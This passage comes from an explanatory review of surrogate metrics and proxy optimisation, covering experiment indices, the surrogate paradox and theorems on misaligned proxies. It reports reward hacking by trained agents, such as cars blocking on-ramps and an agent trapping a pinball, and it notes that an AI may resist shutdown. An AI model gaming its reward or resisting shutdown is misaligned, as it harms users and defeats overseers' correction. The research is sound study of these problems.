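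The outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person had a job. The early signals were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

| Method | Estimated effect on employment (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting all nine years | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Index from one quarter | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Index from six quarters | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Average employment over six quarters | 11.7 | 1.0 |

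An estimate based on six quarters of signals came close to the nine-year effect. Averaging employment over those quarters gave nearly twice the true effect, because the programme helped most at the start and less over time. The average needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the true effect.

The six-quarter index also gave a more precise estimate than the real outcome did, because it leaves out the part of each person's employment history that the early signals can't predict, which is mostly noise when measuring the programme's effect. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, though the rounded figures in the table suggest a reduction of about half. But precision is no sign of accuracy, since the one-quarter index had the smallest standard error of all and missed most of the effect.

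With the data split this way, nobody could have tested whether surrogacy held. A test requires comparing the later outcomes of people who had the same early signals but different treatments, and neither dataset contains all three variables. Athey and colleagues prove that their main conditions have no testable implications for split data. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data would have been compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so nearly all the estimate's precision comes from that assumption.

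Athey and colleagues had only set the rest of the data aside, so they could bring it back and run the tests. When the early signals covered one quarter, people in the programme did 5.2 points better than controls with the same signals. With six quarters of signals, the gap was only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8, so surrogacy passes the test. But the test was too imprecise to rule out a gap of up to about 2 points, nearly a third of the programme's effect.

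Comparability failed its test: after accounting for six quarters of signals, the employment rate in Riverside was 1.1 percentage points lower than among similar people elsewhere, a gap of three standard errors. The index still gave nearly the right answer, which may be because the gap was similar for everyone. Under the paper's formula for the error, a uniform gap lowers the averages for the programme and control groups equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A failure of comparability biases the estimate when the gap varies with the early signals that the programme changes.

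Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments. A new job-training programme could reasonably use the six-quarter index if it worked in the same way as the earlier programmes, but the index's inclusion in the library wouldn't guarantee that.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a news app starts to favour alarming headlines. The change raises an early signal, hours of reading per day, by 0.2. Each hour of reading adds 2 points to how glad users are, a year later, that they have the app. But the headlines also make people anxious, which takes away 1 point whether or not they read more:

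0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6

An index fitted to earlier readers would estimate the effect as 0.2 × 2 = +0.4. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which an action improves a signal and the signal improves the outcome, but the action makes the outcome worse.

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, derives the size of the error in a linear model and finds that the index misses almost all of the direct effect, even if the data used to fit it include people who experienced the change. If half the readers in those data had seen the new headlines, and reading time had a variance of 1 from other causes, the index's estimate would only fall from +0.4 to +0.39. Adding more readers would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

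Surrogacy can also fail when there is no direct path, if a hidden cause affects both the signal and the outcome. In an example adapted from Chen, a person's reading time equals their interest in the news, plus one hour if the app sends them a reminder. How glad they are to have the app equals their reading time plus their interest. A reminder affects gladness only through reading time, so it adds 1. But among people who got no reminder, reading time equals interest, so gladness is twice the reading time. An index fitted to these people would estimate that a reminder adds 2, because the estimate wrongly includes the effect of interest.

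Hidden causes can even make a treatment that improves the early signal worsen the later outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) discusses a made-up drug for irregular heartbeats that works only by making the heartbeat regular. The patients are of two kinds, which the doctors can't tell apart.

| Patients | Share | Effect of the drug on the chance of a regular heartbeat | Effect of a regular heartbeat on the chance of a good outcome |
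|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 30% | −19 points | +98 points |
| Second kind | 70% | +97 points | +1 point |
| Average | | +62 points | +30 points |

Both averages are large and positive. But the drug helps the hearts of patients who hardly benefit from a regular heartbeat and harms the hearts of those who need one. Its overall effect on the outcome is

0.3 × (−0.19 × 0.98) + 0.7 × (0.97 × 0.01) = −0.049

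so about five more patients in every hundred do badly. Yin and colleagues cite a report that a real drug of this type, Tambocor, suppressed irregular heartbeats and led to more than 50,000 deaths.

They also show how to rule out the paradox for yes-or-no signals and outcomes when there is no direct path. The signal's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold, calculated from untreated patients in an earlier study and from how often the signal appears among treated patients in the new one. In the example, the threshold is 0.37 and the effect is 0.30, so the test correctly fails to rule out the paradox. When the effect is below the threshold, some pattern of hidden causes would fit the same data and produce the paradox. To use the test, researchers must already know the signal's causal effect on the outcome, not just the correlation between the two.

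### When is the best choice for the index also best for the outcome?

An index that gets the size of an effect wrong may still lead to the right choice. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) consider policies that choose an action for each person based on their background. They prove that under the three conditions, every policy has the same expected value whether measured by the index or by the real outcome, so the policy that is best for the index is also best for the outcome.

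Choosing well takes less than this. Yang and colleagues show that it is enough for the index to have the right sign, by which they mean that for people of every background, and for any two actions, the index and the outcome agree on which action is better. The index is then decision-sufficient even if it exaggerates every effect tenfold. Where it has the wrong sign, the loss is

average over people of (outcome under the best action − outcome under the chosen action)

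and people for whom the index picks the best action add nothing to it. An error about two nearly equal actions therefore costs little. In the news example the sign is wrong for everyone, so the app adopts the alarming headlines and loses 0.6 points per reader.

The Boston Globe used this method to decide which of its digital subscribers should get a discount. In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, some paid $4.99 a week for eight weeks instead of $6.93. Yang and colleagues used six months of payments and reading habits to predict long-term revenue, and chose a discount policy based on the predictions. They later chose another policy based on the actual long-term revenue, and found no statistically significant difference between the two policies' performance. They estimate that the approach earned the newspaper an extra $4–5 million over three years.

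They also describe how comparability could fail there. Perhaps only devoted subscribers used to read certain kinds of article, so reading them predicted loyalty. If an offer led less devoted subscribers to read the same articles, the index would overestimate how long those subscribers would stay.

### When the agent can help only some people

Agreement about signs is no longer enough when resources are limited. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, call the resulting failure a new surrogate paradox. Suppose the travel company can afford to give half of its users a human helpline, and that half of them are frequent flyers. The helpline has these effects:

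| User | Effect on early signal | Effect on later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional flyer | +3 | +3 |
| Frequent flyer | +5 | +1 |

The helpline is good for everyone by both measures, so with unlimited money the company would correctly offer it to all. If it could pay for only half, the early signal would lead it to choose the frequent flyers, who gain 1 point each. Occasional flyers would have gained 3 points each, and people chosen at random would have gained 2 on average. The company needs the signal to rank people correctly by how much they would benefit.

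Xu and colleagues show that an action can raise a signal and lower the outcome even when the two are strongly correlated. In one of their examples, an action raises the signal by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 for everybody. Half of the people also have a background trait that adds 10 to both the signal and the outcome. The correlation is then 0.94, but a policy based on the signal harms everyone it reaches.

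They propose judging a signal by its surrogate regret, which is how much of the outcome is lost by following the policy that is best for the signal instead of the one that is best for the outcome. They estimated it on 25 million user records from Criteo, an advertising company. The outcome was whether a user bought something. The early signals were whether the user visited the website and whether they were actually exposed to the advert. The budget allowed adverts for 5% to 20% of users.

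The policies based on the signals gained 301 to 730 purchases per million users over showing no adverts. Their regret, or shortfall from the best policy, was 49 to 195 purchases per million. Xu and colleagues describe this as small, but purchases were rare, and the regret amounted to about 7% to 32% of the gain the best policy would have achieved. The signal-based policies still did much better than choosing users at random.

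Policies like these use average effects for groups of similar people. It is harder to tell whether a signal tracks the effect on each individual. Even a randomised trial that measures everything can't fully settle this, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, choose how to use the signal so as to do as well as possible under the least favourable relationship between treated and untreated results that the data allow. If the data are compatible with a serious mismatch, their method gives the signal a weight close to zero. This caution makes predictions worse when the signal is in fact good.

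### Choosing signals from a causal graph

The discussion so far has assumed that someone has already chosen the signals. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how a designer could choose them for an AI system that learns from rewards. The designer lists the goals of a task and asks why each one matters until only fundamental goals are left. Avoiding traffic, for instance, matters because it saves time. For each fundamental goal, the designer picks measurable quantities and draws a graph with an arrow from each quantity to those it affects. Measuring everything would take a lot of resources and would count some things twice, so the designer then looks for a subset that takes few resources to measure and accounts for the rest.

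Shi and Knox say that a chosen set "covers", or accounts for, a quantity if the quantity is in the set, or if it has causes in the graph and the set covers all of them. The definition is recursive, so cover can pass down the graph from causes to effects.

Consider a graph with four quantities. The length of a layover affects whether the user misses the connection. Missing it affects whether they arrive tired, and so does the departure time:

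layover → missed connection → tired arrival ← departure time

The user cares about missed connections and tired arrivals, so the set has to cover both. Suppose the layover and the departure time each take 1 unit of effort to measure, a missed connection takes 4, and a tired arrival takes 5.

| Chosen set | Covers both? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed connection, tired arrival | Yes | 9 |
| Missed connection, departure time | Yes | 5 |
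| Layover, departure time | Yes | 2 |
| Tired arrival | No, it leaves out missed connections | 5 |
| Departure time | No, it leaves out both | 1 |

The cheapest cover consists of two things the user doesn't care about for their own sake. It works because the layover covers missed connections, so both causes of a tired arrival are covered. Shi and Knox prove a simple test for any graph: a set is a cover exactly when every path along the arrows from a quantity with no causes in the graph to a quantity the user cares about passes through at least one member of the set. Finding the cheapest cover is therefore the same problem as finding the cheapest way to cut a network of pipes, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

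The designer has to know the graph, and it can't contain loops. Shi and Knox point out that trip time and collisions affect each other, and they would keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions, because trip time can be measured first. The set then screens off the agent's actions only if there are no hidden common causes, like the two kinds of heart patient, and the actions affect the graph only at its starting points. For example, if the assistant phoned the user at three in the morning to confirm a booking, the call would make them tired without changing the layover or the departure time, so a reward based on those two would not penalise the call.

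A cover also doesn't determine the weights. Shi and Knox make the reward a weighted sum and find the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of made-up results. They design each question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. But even with a good cover, a weighted sum can reward a change by the wrong amount. In the earlier example, lengthening a layover from 40 to 90 minutes cut the chance of missing the connection from 20% to 2%. Another 50 minutes can remove at most the last 2 percentage points, yet a sum that includes minutes of layover would reward both changes equally. The designer can avoid this by replacing minutes in the sum with the chance of a missed connection at each layover length. Shi and Knox give proofs for their method but no experiments, so it is an open question how often designers could draw a good enough graph.

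### Evidence from online platforms

Online platforms test thousands of changes a year by showing different versions to random groups of users, so they have the best evidence on how early signals perform in practice. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked back at 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one. They asked whether an index built from 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as the full 63 days.

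The index and the full data gave the same result about 95% of the time on whether a version had a significant effect and in which direction. Suppose Netflix launches every version with a significant positive effect. Of the versions it would have launched using the index, 79% also qualified on the full data (the precision). Of the versions that qualified on the full data, it would have launched 65% using the index (the recall). None of the versions it would have launched using the index turned out to be significantly harmful.

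The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of versions had no significant effect after 63 days, so always answering "no effect" would have agreed with the full data 79% of the time. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 made up more than a fifth of it. The 65% recall better indicates what the company would lose. Zhang and colleagues calculate that finding as many improvements would take about 53% more tests, but that running tests for two weeks instead of two months could allow up to four times as many tests. For a company that can keep trying new ideas, the early signal is probably worth using.

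Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a workshop. Most of them considered it rare for an effect to change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to beat the simplest signal, which is an early measurement of the outcome itself. But they knew of exceptions, several of which involved the quality of what users saw:

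| Platform | Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Ranked posts with fewer checks for clickbait and other low quality | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook | Sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube | Demoted "trashy" videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
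| Bing | Made search results worse | More effort spent on searching | Users came back less often |

In each case, the worse product scored higher on an early measure of activity. Such cases may be more common than the experts' experience suggests. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies run few long experiments and tend to stop those with large early effects, good or bad, so the later results of such changes often remain unknown. They add that the Boston Globe's comparison of policies had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

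Experts at the workshop raised other doubts about the three conditions. People who use a platform heavily this week tend to do the same next year partly because they have free time, a hidden common cause like interest in the news. A permanent change to a ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after a two-week test ends, so the early signals can't capture its whole effect. And an index learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, can mislead when a company applies it to another kind or starts trying to raise the signal directly. The experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even if a company can run only a few.

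Chen's comparison examines how often a company could notice that its index was wrong. People join the experiment gradually, so when the company has to decide, it knows the final outcomes of those who joined first but only the early signals for everyone else. When surrogacy held and the company knew 5% to 20% of the outcomes, estimates that ignored the signals had a typical error 2.9 to 5.5 times as large as the index's. But when some of the effect bypassed the signals, the index produced wrong estimates with high confidence.

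One can check the index against a method that doesn't assume surrogacy, but the check often misses errors large enough to matter. In one of Chen's simulations with 10,000 users, the index's margins of error became unreliable once 9% of the effect bypassed the signal, but the check usually missed the problem until that share reached 37%. With 100,000 users, those thresholds fell to 3% and 16%. In data from a real email campaign with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the right answer only 7% of the time. The check detected a problem in 11% of trials.

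Chen recommends relying instead on a method called PPI++, which uses the signals only to correct for luck in which outcomes are known:

estimate = effect among people with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among everyone − predicted effect among people with known outcomes)

Suppose the effect among people with known outcomes is 0.30, and the early signals predict an effect of 0.35 for them but only 0.25 for everyone. The people with known outcomes probably happened to respond unusually well, so with λ = 0.5 the method lowers the estimate to 0.25. If the early signals are useless, the adjustment averages out to zero and doesn't bias the estimate. The method's gain in precision is smaller, since ignoring the signals makes the error only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. The method also needs enough known outcomes, from people who are typical of the rest. When purchases were rare, its 95% intervals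 contained the right answer only 85% of the time.

These studies are all about whether an early signal predicts an outcome that matters to the company. Sigerson and colleagues' standard example is a service's number of daily users six months later, and they say that platforms prioritise long-term business results. The Boston Globe wanted revenue and Criteo's clients wanted purchases, while the Netflix study doesn't name its metric. The usual target is retention (whether people keep using a service), which is itself a surrogate for what users value.

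The theory would work equally well if Y were a user's considered judgement, a year later, of whether the service had been good for them. If Y is retention, then even with a perfect index we still have to justify using retention as a stand-in for the value users get. Retention would have to screen off the company's actions from that value, and some actions break this condition. A company that makes its subscription harder to cancel will keep more subscribers, and the early signals may predict this correctly, but the subscribers are worse off.

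## What happens when an agent maximises features that leave something out?

A company that makes its subscription harder to cancel improves something it measures by sacrificing something it doesn't measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of trade-off and ask when it has to end badly for the user.

### A world with a budget

In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that the user values. True utility, U, and the cost of the state both rise with every attribute. A state is possible only if its cost fits a fixed budget and no attribute is below its own lower bound. The agent maximises a subset proxy, which rises with each attribute it includes and omits at least one. The agent starts in some initial state and moves through possible states towards the highest proxy score available. The model assumes nothing else about the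 agent's route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a platform that recommends content. The designer, who is the user here, cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is their sum. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none of the four features can fall below zero, the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the surrogate adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality.

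| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Surrogate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On this route, true utility rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, then falls to 14.1. A designer who checked partway would think the surrogate was working perfectly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, utility also rises and then falls, and it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the surrogate includes.

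### Why the omitted attributes fall to their minimum

A state can have the highest score only if every attribute that the surrogate leaves out is at its lower bound. If one of these attributes were above its bound, lowering it slightly would leave the score unchanged and free up some of the budget. The agent could then raise the score by using that budget on an attribute that the surrogate includes.

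This proof requires all the attributes to draw on the same budget. It shows where the agent ends up but not how soon. It also doesn't show that the user is worse off, because the gains on the mentioned attributes may outweigh the losses on the others.

To prove harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. For every utility level u, the set of states that fit the budget and are worth at least u must be compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. This set is defined without regard to the lower bounds. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the world bad.

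Their theorem is that this condition holds exactly when every subset proxy is dangerous in the following sense. For any utility level, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually push utility to that level or below, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Compactness leads to this result because it guarantees that, among the states worth at least u, one has the highest score. If the agent can lower an unmentioned attribute a little further, it can beat that score by the same exchange as before, so it must end up in a state worth less than u.

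### Too weak and too strong

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth's example has two attributes, which could be happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

U = x + y

Each extra unit of an attribute takes twice as much to produce as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the surrogate includes only x.

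| State | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Highest score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| A good start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A poor start | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An agent that starts from (3, 3) makes things worse, but one that starts from (2, 2) makes them slightly better. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. The theorem proves harm only when the lower bounds are low enough. If beauty could fall to −1, for instance, the agent would finish at about (4.29, −1), worth 3.29, which is less than either starting point is worth.

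The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than some floor, the set of states worth at least that floor includes everything that fits the budget. That set is unbounded, since attributes can always fall further when we ignore their lower bounds. To show that harm can still occur, Neth maps U into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)). This preserves the ranking of states, so the agent finishes in the same corner and the user still prefers (3, 3).

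### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the start.

The agent ends up with every attribute that the features leave out at its minimum. Under Minimal Balance, no state with an attribute at its minimum is best, so the agent misses the best state. Under Actual Balance, every such state is worse than the starting state, so the agent makes things worse. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a state worse than the starting one cannot be best.

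In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the agent starts. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because the best state without beauty is worth only 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

Each condition assumes something different about how precisely we can measure the user's utility:

| Condition | Consequence of maximising the surrogate | What has to be meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Utility falls below any chosen level if lower bounds are low enough | Utility on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature |
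| Actual Balance | Utility ends below where it started | The ranking of states |
| Minimal Balance | Utility ends below the best possible | Which states are best |

Actual Balance doesn't require the ranking to be complete. The traveller who has no settled price for an hour of flying could still prefer the present arrangement to any arrangement in which they always arrive exhausted.

Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where a good settlement wouldn't leave everyone who lacked a representative with nothing. Actual Balance assumes the world is already fairly well-rounded. This is plausible for an academic department whose papers have some significance, because no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance. It is less plausible when the starting point is bad. Actual Balance also depends on the omitted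 attribute's lower bound, and would hold from (2, 2) as well if beauty could fall to −1.

### Two kinds of loss

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best possible state minus the utility of the state where the agent ends up. In the example, this is about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the final one. This is 1.75 when the agent starts from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when it starts from (2, 2).

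Which of these matters depends on the alternative. If the only other option is to leave things alone, an agent that starts from (2, 2) is worth using. If the designer could instead give up some utility to find and maximise true utility, the ideal loss is the most that doing so would be worth. A designer who saw only the improvement from 4 to 4.25 might never consider giving up 1 unit of utility to measure beauty, although the result would be worth 5.64.

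### When does leaving something out do no harm?

In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the surrogate is y. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the agent chooses (0, 5), which has the highest possible true utility, 10. The user values x, but each unit of the budget adds more utility when it goes to y. Minimal Balance fails here, and y alone is enough to choose correctly.

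Within the model, maximising a surrogate that includes only one attribute is harmless exactly when Minimal Balance fails. A surrogate that includes several attributes must also weight them correctly against each other, or it can go wrong in the way Cross and colleagues describe for trade-off proxies.

Leaving out an attribute can also be harmless if it doesn't compete with the others for resources, but the model assumes that attributes do compete. Suppose happiness and beauty had separate budgets, with 2ˣ ≤ 10 and 2ʸ ≤ 10. The agent could then maximise happiness without affecting beauty. The surrogate would give it no reason to lower beauty or to protect it, so the user would be safe only if the agent's actions left beauty unchanged.

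With the shared budget of 20, the best state, (3.32, 3.32), has the same happiness as (3.32, 0), which is worth half as much. Any score computed from happiness alone is the same for both states, so no adjustment to the score would help, and happiness is not a sufficient feature.

### Surrogates that are only correlated with value

Some surrogates measure nothing that the user values for its own sake, but designers use them because they tend to rise and fall with something the user does value. Neth points out that the proof about unmentioned attributes also covers these surrogates, because true utility does not appear in the proof.

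Suppose the user cares only about x, the agent maximises y, and the budget is still 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If people have so far seen only the states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the two attributes are perfectly correlated in their experience. The agent will nevertheless finish at (0, 4.25), the worst possible outcome for the user. The attributes rose together while there was budget to spare, but once the budget runs out, more of one means less of the other. Unlike the surrogate paradox, this failure requires neither a hidden cause nor a side effect that bypasses the signal.

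In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define such surrogates relative to a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A surrogate is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the surrogate earns less true reward than the base policy. Like actual proxy loss, this compares the agent with the status quo.

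In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the surrogate is average speed. The two are correlated in normal traffic, but the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so this behaviour had little effect on the correlation.

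Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let g be how much the new policy raises the surrogate above the base policy's level, and let G be the same for the true reward, both measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To calculate it, divide how often the new policy reaches each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy does, average these ratios over what the new policy does, and subtract 1. Then

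G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

We can think of the surrogate as having one part that follows the true reward and another that is unrelated to it. The unrelated part averages zero under the base policy, but it is high in some situations, and a new policy can lead the agent into those situations more often. The square root is the most the new policy could gain this way.

The limit doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in such cases, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad. They train agents to do as well as possible under the worst true reward compatible with r. Their guarantee is tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues', but it rules out harm in the same cases.

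Laidlaw and colleagues also tested agents that receive a penalty for diverging from the base policy. The penalty can apply to the actions alone or to the resulting combinations of situations and actions. The table gives the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Surrogate, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
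|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. Penalising actions alone failed in two of the three simulations. In the glucose simulation, whose surrogate puts the cost of insulin ahead of health, giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little but leads to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The broader penalty improved on the base policy every time, but it achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulation, where the surrogate omits the political damage some decisions cause.

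The results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would be in practice. For each type, Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the strength that produced the most true reward, which a designer couldn't identify without measuring true reward. Their theory gives a formula for choosing a strength, but it requires r, which nobody can estimate without measuring true reward for at least a sample of cases.

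### Holding the other attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the surrogate correctly values the mentioned attributes given the current level of the rest, every gain in its score is an equal gain in true utility. In Neth's example, an agent that kept beauty at 2 could raise happiness from 2 to 4, for a true utility of 6. If both started at 3, it could raise happiness to 3.58, for a true utility of 6.58. Both are much better than the 4.25 that an unrestricted agent achieves.

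Neth objects that designers leave attributes out largely because they can't measure them, and it is hard to hold constant something that nobody can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. One could tell the agent to change the world as little as possible, but they expect this to be hard to do reliably.

### Changing the surrogate

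A designer could also replace the surrogate before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility it provides per extra unit of cost. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, which uses the whole budget and is worth 6, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness because raising it costs a quarter as much. The designer should therefore have the agent maximise beauty until the two sensitivities are equal, at (3.32, 3.32). True utility rises up to that point as the agent gives up happiness for beauty, but an agent that kept going would end at (0, 4.25).

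Maximising a surrogate built from the most sensitive attributes provably improves true utility for small enough changes. For this to hold, the agent must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly compared with how often the designer intervenes. A wasteful agent might sacrifice a lot of an attribute the surrogate omits for a tiny gain in the surrogate. If the designer has to plan for the worst such agent, the best plan is to switch it off immediately.

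Combining both remedies gives a stronger result. If the agent always trades between the most and least sensitive attributes and holds everything else fixed, it converges to the best possible state. The proof assumes compactness, diminishing returns in utility, and costs whose rate of increase never falls as attributes grow.

Neth objects that any attribute might become the most or least sensitive, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Calculating the sensitivities also requires measuring true utility. A designer who could do both would have little need for a surrogate. Neth's other objection, that the proof relies on compactness, seems less serious. Squeezing utility into a limited range multiplies every sensitivity in a given state by the same factor, so the designer would still pick the same attributes.

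Neth also mentions the option of maximising several surrogates at once and requiring the agent to do well on all of them. This helps if different surrogates cover different attributes, but not if they all omit the same one.

### Stopping early

Early stopping requires less information, because the designer only has to know whether true utility is rising or falling. The designer lets the agent maximise the surrogate, stops it when true utility starts to fall, and then looks for a better surrogate.

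Neth considers this plausible for public policy and to some extent for AI, but raises difficulties. True utility may fall from the start, so stopping the agent limits the loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. An AI system may resist being switched off. If true utility depends on things nobody measures, the designer may not be able to tell whether it is falling. Even if the designer sees a fall, something else may have caused it, such as a natural disaster, and stopping the agent could then make things worse.

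Harm may also appear late, as it did after Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality checks. A designer who waited for user activity to fall before stopping the optimisation would have waited far too long.

The score gives little warning of a sharp fall in true utility. In the example that starts from (4, 2), the agent can raise beauty from 2 to 4 and end with the same true utility it started with, 6. Raising beauty by another 0.25 reduces true utility to 4.25. Someone watching only the score would see slow progress just when the losses are largest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar point about general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation before they start.

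### Choosing at random among good actions

A quantilizer applies such a limit to each choice. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction, q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the main guarantee. If q is 0.1, the expected harm from using the quantilizer is at most ten times that from using the base distribution, because no action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution.

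Suppose 5% of a user's own bookings leave them tired, and each of these lowers their utility by 2 units, an average loss of 0.1 per booking. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 whose score ignores tiredness would lose the user at most 1 unit per booking on average, because even if every tiring booking were in the top-scoring tenth, only half of that tenth would be tiring. An agent that always took the highest-scoring flight could lose the user 2 units every time.

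Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this kind of guarantee depends on how good the omitted part of utility can be. If there is an upper limit, quantilizing has the best guarantee. Without one, a few hidden benefits may be all that makes the base distribution acceptable. For example, the user might take some expensive flights to see their family, and a quantilizer that ranks flights by price and hours would drop those trips and keep the tiring ones. Carey proves that copying the user has the best guarantee in such cases, unless there is a limit to how bad the omitted part can be. If there is, maximising the score may be better still.

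Carey also trained agents on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor surrogates. An agent rewarded for moving a car to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. Another, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of hopping, and a third, rewarded for its pinball score, trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat these agents on all three tasks. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantees applied.

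It is hard to know how small q should be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The limit from Laidlaw and colleagues shows how this can happen. For a single choice, a quantilizer has a divergence, D, of 1/q − 1. For scores that follow a bell curve and a correlation of 0.8, the table shows the change in true reward if the correlation holds among the best-scoring actions, and the worst change the limit allows.

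| Top fraction | Gain in surrogate | True change if the correlation holds | Worst true change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | +0.64 | +0.25 |
| 20% | 1.40 | +1.12 | +0.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | +1.40 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | +2.13 | −4.13 |

Choosing from the top 20% is certain to help, but choosing from the top 1% could do serious harm. The correlation must be above 0.96 to rule out harm at 1%. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information a surrogate can carry about the true reward, some surrogate within that limit still beats the status quo if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough.

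MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes ten choices separately with q = 0.1, it can follow some sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as often as the base distribution would, so the guarantee is almost worthless. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer that builds other agents has no particular reason to make them quantilizers.

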